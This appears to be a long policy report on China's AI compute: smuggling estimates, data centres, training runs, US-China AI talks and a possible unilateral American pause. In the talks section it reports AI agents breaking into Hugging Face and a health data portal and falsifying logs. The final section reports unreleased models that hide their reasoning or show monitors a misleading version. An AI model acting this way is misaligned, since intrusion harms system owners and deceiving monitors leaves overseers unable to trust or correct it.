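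DeepSeek also openly uses methods developed elsewhere. V4 uses Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters that the American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024. Moonshot adapted Muon for large models and added a fix for its instability. DeepSeek used Moonshot's version but left out the fix, which V4's design made unnecessary. V4 also includes two techniques that the report credits to OpenAI's publications.

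Ideas also spread from China to other countries. *Complex KDA* (2026), a study with European Commission and Swiss funding, builds on Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's method for reducing the computing resources needed to process long texts. DeepSeek has published the code for several of its methods, so American companies can use them too. This doesn't disprove the allegation that DeepSeek also trained on the answers of American models, since a laboratory can develop its own methods and still train on another model's answers. But the methods described here are ways to train a model efficiently, which another model's answers mostly don't reveal.

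Most of DeepSeek's researchers learned their skills in China. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of the researchers who wrote five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Tighter American visa rules would therefore have made little difference to how most of DeepSeek's researchers were trained.

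## How much computing power China has for training

DeepSeek and Moonshot probably trained their latest models on a few thousand Blackwells each, a tiny share of the chips that Chinese companies can use. Estimates from 2026 put the total at roughly 3 to 6 million H100-equivalents, including chips rented abroad. Most of these chips aren't used to train models, and no government has published a count of the smuggled or rented ones.

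Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate of smuggling is the most detailed. It estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the computing power in China, the low end about a fifth, and the high end more than half.

Every smuggled chip leaves a legal supply chain outside China and reaches a buyer in China. Epoch AI therefore estimates the total twice, once from the chips leaving supply chains and once from the chips reaching buyers, and blends the two estimates. Each estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program picks a random value for every unknown from its plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result.

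### Chips that left legal channels

Epoch AI lists twelve cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists reported diverted or missing chips. The smallest involved a student with six A100s. The twelve cases total about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s, but two cases make up nearly 90 percent of that computing power. The front buyer in the Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed's missing chips account for 111,000.

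Some of the allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The simulation therefore counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and anything from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also reduces the total by about a fifth for errors in the reporting. The remaining step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light. Its median is about 25 percent. With middle values throughout, the calculation is roughly:

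(106,000 + 56,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

The three numbers in brackets stand for Super Micro, Megaspeed and the other ten cases. The simulation gives a slightly lower median of 530,000, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The result depends most on the detection rate. Epoch AI's main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent for this rate, though a note gives 10 to 60. In the rough calculation above, a rate of 10 percent gives about 1.5 million and a rate of 80 percent gives about 190,000, so varying this one assumption covers nearly the whole interval.

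Nobody can measure the detection rate, because the number of undetected cases is unknown. Epoch AI based its figure partly on estimates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than other smuggling, because investigators who catch a regular smuggler also learn about earlier shipments. That is sensible, but the detection rate for chip smuggling could easily be half or twice the rate for tax evasion.

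The estimate also depends heavily on when someone makes it. Bloomberg published its Megaspeed figures in December 2025, and prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges in March 2026. Before these two disclosures, the listed cases totaled at most 30,000 H100-equivalents, and the same formula would have given about 100,000. Another case as large as these could again raise the estimate a lot.

Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000, which seems too strong. If Megaspeed's chips are in warehouses, as Nvidia says, the known allegations add up to only about 170,000, and whether the total exceeds 300,000 depends on how much smuggling has gone undetected.

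### Chips on sale in China

The second estimate ignores how chips leave and counts the trade inside China, where dealers can sell them openly. It multiplies the number of dealers by the chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips each. It also assumes that dealers handle about 82 percent of smuggled chips, while companies that arrange their own imports account for the rest. The middle of each range gives:

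75 dealers × 1,600 chips ÷ 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips

A few very large dealers can push the total well above this. One dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips in about three months of 2025, while the United States was blocking the H20. Epoch AI allows for dealers selling at a rate of up to about 40,000 chips a year during those months. The *Financial Times* put all sales of smuggled chips in the same period at more than $1 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents.

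The estimate for both years combined is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It relies mostly on what dealers told reporters, and dealers have reasons to exaggerate their stock. The estimate may also count a chip twice if it passes from one dealer to another. The range for the number of dealers is wider for 2025, at 20 to 200, because fewer journalists were counting them.

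### Blending the two estimates

Epoch AI gives more weight to the first estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. Yet the blended median of 660,000 is closer to the second, because averaging two estimates can raise the median when one high value is enough to pull up the average. Suppose each estimate had an equal chance of being 250,000, 500,000 or 1.5 million, so that both medians were 500,000. Five of the nine equally likely pairs would average 875,000 or more, making the blended median 875,000. Averaging also makes extreme values rarer, which narrows the interval.

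This narrowing is justified only to the extent that the errors in the two estimates are independent. Five of the twelve cases provide evidence for both estimates, and some of the chips that the *Financial Times* counted may have come from Super Micro's front buyer, so the published interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

### The earlier estimates by CNAS and ChinaTalk

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its simulation covers two kinds of smuggler: shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and cloud companies set up as fronts to buy in bulk and pass some of the chips on.

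CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The listings that stated how much stock the seller had averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards, which implies around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, took the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own simulation for 2025.

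| Year | Earlier estimate, chips | Earlier estimate, H100-equivalents | Epoch AI, chips | Epoch AI, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 103,000 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 312,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

The chip counts are fairly close. Much of the remaining difference comes from the mix of chip models, since Epoch AI assumes that smugglers brought in more H100s and H200s in 2024 and more Blackwells in 2025. ChinaTalk's total is 452,000 H100-equivalents because it counts each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100, although CNAS assumed that about a third were A100s.

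The agreement among the three estimates is weak evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS number, and Epoch AI took its ranges for the number and size of dealers largely from CNAS. All three rely on many of the same news reports. The two later estimates also use the Super Micro indictment, which alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI thanks the people behind both earlier estimates for their feedback, which probably improved its estimate but made it less independent. If the dealers who talked to reporters in 2024 were not typical, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

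### A gap in Malaysia's trade records

Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a September 2026 finding that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could produce such a gap, because the importer can legally declare the servers in China, while the exporter has a reason to hide their destination.

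The missing $3.2 billion would buy about 70,000 to 90,000 chips at $35,000 to $45,000 each. That is about 90,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were all H100s, or 160,000 if they were all Blackwells. These totals are between a seventh and a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

The two countries' records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods travelling through a third country, and some of the servers may have contained no AI chips. Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling. The sum can't be added to the 660,000, since it may include chips from the known cases. But the sum makes the lowest estimates of smuggling harder to believe, because it covers only one route and doesn't rely on dealers' claims or an assumed detection rate.

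### The national total

In April 2026 ChinaTalk added up every source of Chinese computing power that it could estimate:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
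| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal purchases are the best-documented part of China's computing power because they appear in the sellers' accounts. Huawei supplied about 700,000 of the Chinese-made H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei had by then overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of new computing power, at least by the speeds on Huawei's specification sheets.

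Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out rented chips, because nobody moved them into China. Rented chips are the largest item in ChinaTalk's table and among the least certain. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would answer.

ChinaTalk checked the total by estimating how much computing power China's AI services and developers need. It calculated that running models for users requires 237,000 H100-equivalents working continuously. Machines that serve users are busy only about 55 percent of the time, so China would need about 431,000 installed for this purpose. Training needs another 128,000, bringing the sum to about 558,000. If only 20 percent of China's chips are in use at any moment, the total is 2.8 million.

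This total matches the first, and the two writers did not share their numbers beforehand, but the check can rule out only very high or very low totals. It assumes 20 percent, which is a guess based on conversations and commonly suggested figures. At 10 percent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million.

Newer estimates are higher. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that in October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put Chinese computing power at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including about 1 million rented abroad. The institute expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with US-designed chips providing about 65 percent of it.

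ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated in November that Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million H100-equivalents abroad, roughly a fifth of their total, which implies a total of about 6 million. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative. Growth during 2026 could explain most of the increase from 2.8 to 4.6 million, because Huawei alone will probably add 880,000 that year. Growth probably can't explain an increase to 6 million, so the new model must also use a different counting method.

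China publishes its own figures. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* reports that the country's AI computing power reached 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year. An exaflop is 10^18 operations per second. Chinese statistics usually count 16-bit operations, and if this figure does too, it equals about 2.6 million H100s. A forecast for 2026 by the market researcher IDC and the server maker Inspur, reported in Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, is almost the same at 2,576.5 exaflops. The Institute for Progress's estimate, excluding the rented chips, is higher at about 3.6 million H100s. It is unclear whether the Chinese figures include smuggled chips, which data centres might prefer not to report.

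Even estimates for the whole world, which rely mainly on sales by a few public companies, contain large errors. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. This had raised its world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than its median estimate for all chips smuggled into China.

The United States has far more computing power than China. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of about seven to one. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about sixteen times as much computing power for training as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind.

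The totals go out of date quickly because the new computing power sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Chips smuggled by the end of 2025 will therefore provide a shrinking share of the computing power a competitive laboratory needs, and smuggling would have to grow just as fast to keep up.

### Why most chips are not available for training

Chinese companies already use most of their computing power to run models for users, in services such as chatbots, recommendations in shopping and video apps, and surveillance. ChinaTalk estimates that these services need more than three times as many installed chips as training does. A Chinese official forecasts that running models will take 85 percent of the country's AI computing capacity by 2030.

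The chips also belong to many owners. One dealer told the *New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. A company would need many orders of that size, in compatible machines, to build a large training cluster. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia won't repair smuggled hardware, which matters more in a cluster, where one faulty machine can delay the rest.

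Jensen Huang has argued that China has enough computing power for the most advanced AI because its companies can link four or ten times as many weaker chips where energy is plentiful. He also said that China makes 60 percent of the world's mainstream chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that most of these are chips for cars and household appliances, which are useless for training a language model. Chinese companies would have to gather a larger share of the suitable chips in one place than any American laboratory does, even though they compete fiercely with each other.

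Huang is right that using more chips can partly make up for using weaker ones, as Huawei showed when it trained Pangu Ultra on Ascend chips. But China still has to make or obtain the extra chips.

Computing power rented abroad is unusually suitable for training, because it mostly consists of recent Nvidia chips in large data centres. By November 2026, ChinaTalk counted these chips as a third of the computing power that China could use to train the most advanced models. In April, it had written that long-distance communication delays probably made them unusable for large training runs. The later view is more convincing, because the chips have to exchange data quickly with each other during training, but a developer in Beijing can wait a fraction of a second for a data centre in Malaysia to respond.

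ChinaTalk counts every cluster of more than 2,000 chips as computing power for training, and its figures imply that about three-fifths of China's total qualifies. This definition is generous, because 2,000 H100s would need four years for a training run of 10^26 operations.

### From chips to training runs

At 40 percent utilisation, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a run of 10^26 operations needs:

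10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million H100-days

A company with 50,000 H100s could complete it in 58 days. The following table shows how long various groups of chips would take if someone could link them all and use them for nothing else:

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| The most a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies before its suppliers need a licence | 758 | More than 10 years |
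| 2,500 Blackwells, the upper end of the main estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5,600 | 17 months |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 | 36 days |
| ChinaTalk's estimate of chips needed for all Chinese training | 128,000 | 23 days |
| Chips smuggled through 2025 (Epoch AI's median) | 660,000 | 4 days |
| Chips rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | 1.2 million | 2 to 3 days |

The bottom rows are only for comparing sizes, because nobody could link all the smuggled chips together. Even so, the uncertainty covers far more chips than a single training run uses. The two ends of Epoch AI's interval differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 26 clusters of 50,000.

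ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers need about 298 million H100-hours a year for training runs and experiments. It started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for V3, raised that figure by half in case DeepSeek had understated it, and estimated how many such runs and experiments China's laboratories carry out. At 40 percent utilisation, the total equals about four runs of 10^26 operations each, spread over some twenty organisations. The estimate may be too low for 2026, because training V4-Pro took three times as many operations as training V3.

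A run of 10^26 operations is also larger than a good model needs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

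Several Chinese companies could therefore probably assemble enough chips for a training run as large as those behind many of the best American models of 2026. They would find it harder to match the additional computing power that American companies use to test new methods, repeat failed runs and serve customers. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Chinese companies would also need equally good methods and data to repeat Anthropic's results with the same number of operations.

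### The largest known clusters

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China whose size outsiders have estimated. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site had the computing power of 19,000 Nvidia H100 chips in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 by August. Another building should bring the total to the equivalent of 104,000 by the end of 2026.

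Epoch AI made the estimate largely from satellite pictures. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that the number and size of the cooling units show how much heat the buildings can get rid of, and therefore how much electricity the machines can use. Epoch AI then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were likely to be inside, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. It checked the power figure against the site's substation and backup generators. Coloured streaks on the cooling fans showed which buildings were running.

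Satellite pictures can't show whether the chips work as one cluster or what they are computing. The site has several buildings in separate zones, and Huawei may divide its capacity among many customers. If Huawei used the whole site for one training run at 30 percent utilisation, which might be more realistic for Ascend chips, 10^26 operations would take 48 days.

Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Colossus 2 therefore has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk estimates that all Chinese companies together rent about that much computing power abroad.

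Other large Chinese sites are under construction or hard to assess. Huawei's campus at Wuhu could reach 151,000 H100-equivalents by December 2027. In August 2026 Envision, a Chinese green-technology company, opened a campus at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. Global Times says the campus houses the world's largest single AI computing unit but does not say how many chips it has. China also has 52 computing centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each, according to 24 Chasa. A centre with 10,000 Ascend 910Bs would need more than two years to perform 10^26 operations.

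The biggest clusters that Chinese companies use are probably in Malaysia. ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch AI's data that sites with likely Chinese tenants in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor hold about 94 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks at overseas sites with such tenants. Each would have more than 200,000 H100-equivalents on average, over twice as many as Horinger. DayOne, which runs the two largest, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance.

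The November 2026 rule on renting could cut Chinese companies off from much of this computing power. For every tenth of China's rented computing power that the rule stops, ChinaTalk expects that by the end of 2028 Chinese companies will be a little over a month later in reaching a given amount of computing power for advanced training. The effect depends on how many licences BIS grants and how broadly it interprets the exemption for recommender systems, which matters a great deal for a company like ByteDance.

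### The largest known training runs

The largest Chinese training runs whose size outsiders can calculate from published figures took about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the run in the table. Huawei's Pangu Ultra took about 1.1 × 10^25 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro about 9.7 × 10^24. Moonshot's Kimi K3 may have taken more, because the upper estimate for its cluster is 3,000 Blackwell chips, which could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in three months.

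Meituan, a food-delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on a much larger cluster, with 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham examines this claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. It is hard to infer the size of the training run from the number of chips alone. If the model were sparse, with 50 billion active parameters, and trained on 30 trillion tokens, training would take about 9 × 10^24 operations. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 910Cs could finish that in about nine days at 30 percent utilisation.

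Reports that a company trained its model on Chinese chips can also refer to very different amounts of training. Reuters reported that DeepSeek did some of V4's training on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Cunningham notes that Huawei never specified which stage. If the Ascend chips were used for post-training, that would fit the evidence in V4's weights that DeepSeek began pretraining on Blackwells.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, people who build Chinese models repeatedly told visitors that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* concludes that China's most advanced training still relies largely on Blackwell-class machines accessed through partners abroad. Traces of Blackwells in the weights of six leading models from four Chinese laboratories support this conclusion.

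Larger runs may well have taken place without outsiders knowing. The known figures come mostly from companies that publish their models' weights and token counts. ByteDance, probably the largest Chinese user of rented chips, keeps its main models closed.

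## The 2026 talks between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Both governments have confirmed that they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Trump and his treasury secretary have also described understandings on "joint guardrails" and military AI, but only in spoken remarks. Neither side has announced anything that would limit the training of AI models.

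| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use the term | China "respects" the American wording |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump said in November that the leaders agreed some were needed | Not in the official summary |
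| Humans in military decisions | The US treasury secretary said in November that the leaders agreed | Not in the official summary |

### The September agreement

The AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks, and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng lead both. They held a first session on AI during trade consultations in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September, according to China's Commerce Ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

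After Xi's state visit ended on 25 September, the two governments published almost identical sentences about the dialogue and the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council promised one "in November 2026". It is unclear whether that exchange took place.

Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments have not explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what they would tell each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks each country would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work.

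Triolo's example of a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. There are precedents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

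An incident channel is much easier to agree on than a limit on training because neither country needs to know how many chips the other has. But a useful warning might reveal what an unreleased model can do, so both governments would have a reason to say little. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

Trump did not want to go much further in September. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. But Xi said publicly at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). After the visit, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and accused China of wanting to stop American progress, according to CBS News' *Trump and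 Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next talks to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and neither government has reported any such exchange.

China's official summary of the meeting had one line on AI (Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*). It said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI's security risks and keep it under human control. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", without saying what they were. He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions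 of dollars of value" (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). These remarks were friendlier to regulation than anything he had said in September, but committed neither country to a particular rule.

Bessent gave the only account of an understanding on military AI, in a television interview on 20 November. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an attack and the drones then chose their own targets, that would break the first commitment but not the second. The difference matters in practice because the Pentagon announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September.

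No written statement released after the talks includes the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi reached a similar but narrower understanding that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their written accounts (Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024)).

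### How chips and copying enter the talks

Bessent is in charge of the AI dialogue, but he has been one of the main sources of pressure on Chinese AI companies. In July 2026, after the White House accused Moonshot of copying Claude, he said that sanctions and blacklisting would be "on the table". China's Commerce Ministry replied by accusing the United States of "AI hegemonism" (NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models*). In November he pushed through the new rule on renting chips abroad, according to a Politico report cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

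China has objected to each of these measures while continuing to talk with the US. On 9 September, the Commerce Ministry rejected the US agencies' distillation accusations and threatened countermeasures, but it also offered "constructive and professional discussions" through the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The first session of the dialogue took place about two weeks later.

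The ministry also called the copying accusations further proof that the United States was trying to monopolise computing power, and said they seemed designed to justify unfair terms in American companies' user agreements, such as restrictions on where customers may be located (Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*).

The US Commerce Department announced the rule on rented chips on 16 November, and the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's Foreign Ministry called it "typical economic coercion". China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)).

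China can retaliate strongly. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, and restricted exports of them during the 2025 trade war. It had also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, still thought Beijing should avoid new controls on rare earths and negotiate with the friendlier parts of Trump's team (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

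The reported outcomes of the September and November meetings include no exchange of chips for limits on AI. China wants the United States to settle the chip dispute through consultation, but it has publicly treated the dispute as a matter of fair trade and has not publicly offered restraint on AI in return. When Trump allowed H200 sales, he asked for a share of the revenue and announced no condition about how China develops AI. So far, the two governments have treated chips as part of a bargain over tariffs and minerals, which they negotiate alongside AI safety.

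### What Chinese officials and researchers propose

China's Foreign Ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun has called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). The Commerce Ministry emphasises open-source models and shared access to AI, which would suit China because its companies publish strong models but lack chips.

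Chinese proposals increasingly cover the risk that people could lose control of AI. Thorbecke reports that the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a government policy document from September, explicitly added this risk. Officials also plan legislation covering the full life cycle of AI systems. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, says that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, will require international cooperation to keep every country safe. A safety laboratory in Shanghai tested five leading open-weight models and found early forms of abilities that could lead to a loss of control.

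Some Chinese companies have recently begun to act on these concerns. Tencent published independent evaluations of its Hy4 model's most serious risks, and DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4-Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model. But Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, which found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6 percent.

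The proposals would give the two governments much to discuss, especially on testing, but none would limit how much computing power a country uses for training.

### Do export controls help or hinder an agreement?

Bessent said in May that the United States could hold AI talks with China because it was "in the lead" (CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026)). In November he said the country had to stay ahead and that the government was putting proper chip restrictions in place (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Together, these remarks amount to an argument that export controls give the United States leverage, because they preserve its lead and a country that is behind has more reason to negotiate.

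Chris McGuire, the former White House official who criticised the H200 licences, says that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, and that this belief complicates talks on cooperation. If he is right, tighter controls might make an agreement more likely by convincing Beijing that it can't win the race.

Washington could also offer to relax the controls if China accepted limits on AI. But this conflicts with using the controls to preserve a lead, because every chip the deal let China buy would shrink that lead. Beijing would also have little reason to accept if it expected the next administration or Congress to restore the controls.

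Critics think the controls make Beijing distrust American motives. Chen Hong of East China Normal University describes the November rule as part of a policy of "technological containment", driven by domestic political pressure and rivalry between US departments. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American companies have used the idea of a race with China to promote export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation, and that this has undermined international cooperation. One of its sources, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, says it is an "open secret" that attaching the word China to a proposal helps get it through Washington. Chinese officials who believe this argument have good reason to suspect that future American warnings about AI also serve a commercial purpose.

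Chinese statements support part of this argument. The ministries say that the United States stretches the idea of national security and that its accusations of copying are a pretext for protecting American companies. Thorbecke adds that Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential threats from AI as American fearmongering. But Beijing's own policy now covers the risk of losing control of AI, and Xi has raised human control of AI at two summits. Chinese leaders evidently distrust the American case for chip controls, but they have not treated all concern about AI safety as a trick.

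The distrust is mutual. In September, Trump said China wanted to "stop our progress", accusing Beijing of using safety talks to hold back a competitor. Beijing accuses Washington of using security rules for the same purpose.

Events in 2026 don't support either argument in its strongest form. If American pressure made talks impossible, Beijing would probably have withdrawn after the distillation accusations or the November rule. Instead, it held the first AI session soon after the accusations, and Xi took almost the same position on AI in Shenzhen as he had in Washington. But there is no public sign that the pressure has produced any concession either. China has announced no limit on its AI development in response to the controls, and the dialogue and the incident channel require very little of it.

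Another problem with the leverage argument is that an agreement also needs a willing American government. Trump explained his refusal to slow down or open up by pointing to the American lead: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The lead that Bessent says makes talks possible is therefore also Trump's reason for not offering much in them. Trump's remarks in November about moderate regulations suggest this could change, but he didn't connect them to export controls.

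If Washington did want to trade, H200s would probably be a weak offer, because Beijing already restricts imports of them. Access to rented chips would be a stronger one. Rented chips provide perhaps a fifth of Chinese companies' computing power, and many are Blackwells, which China can't buy legally. Large-scale renting now depends on BIS licences, so the US government could approve some licences in return for Chinese commitments.

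The two presidents are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce expires on 10 January. A deal involving chips would face opposition in Congress, where Democrats warned in September against loosening restrictions on chip sales to China (DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*).

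## A pause by American companies alone

The US and China have not agreed to limit AI training, but American companies could pause on their own, and some of their employees want them to. The usual objection is that Chinese companies would overtake them. Most measurements put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind, so American companies could probably pause for a few months and keep their lead. They could keep it through a year-long pause only if Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American models.

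### What American companies have promised

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's term for AI). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team test that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards.

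None of these checks limits how strong a model may be or how fast a company may train it. The accord names no common auditor or testing method and isn't legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

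Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI are discussing much stronger measures. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

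Some employees favor keeping future models inside the companies, which could still sell narrower products based on them. Others favor stopping the training of new models. Keeping models internal would protect the American lead from copying, but it would do less for safety, because an unreleased model can still escape its developers' control. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed pretraining for one model to improve security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

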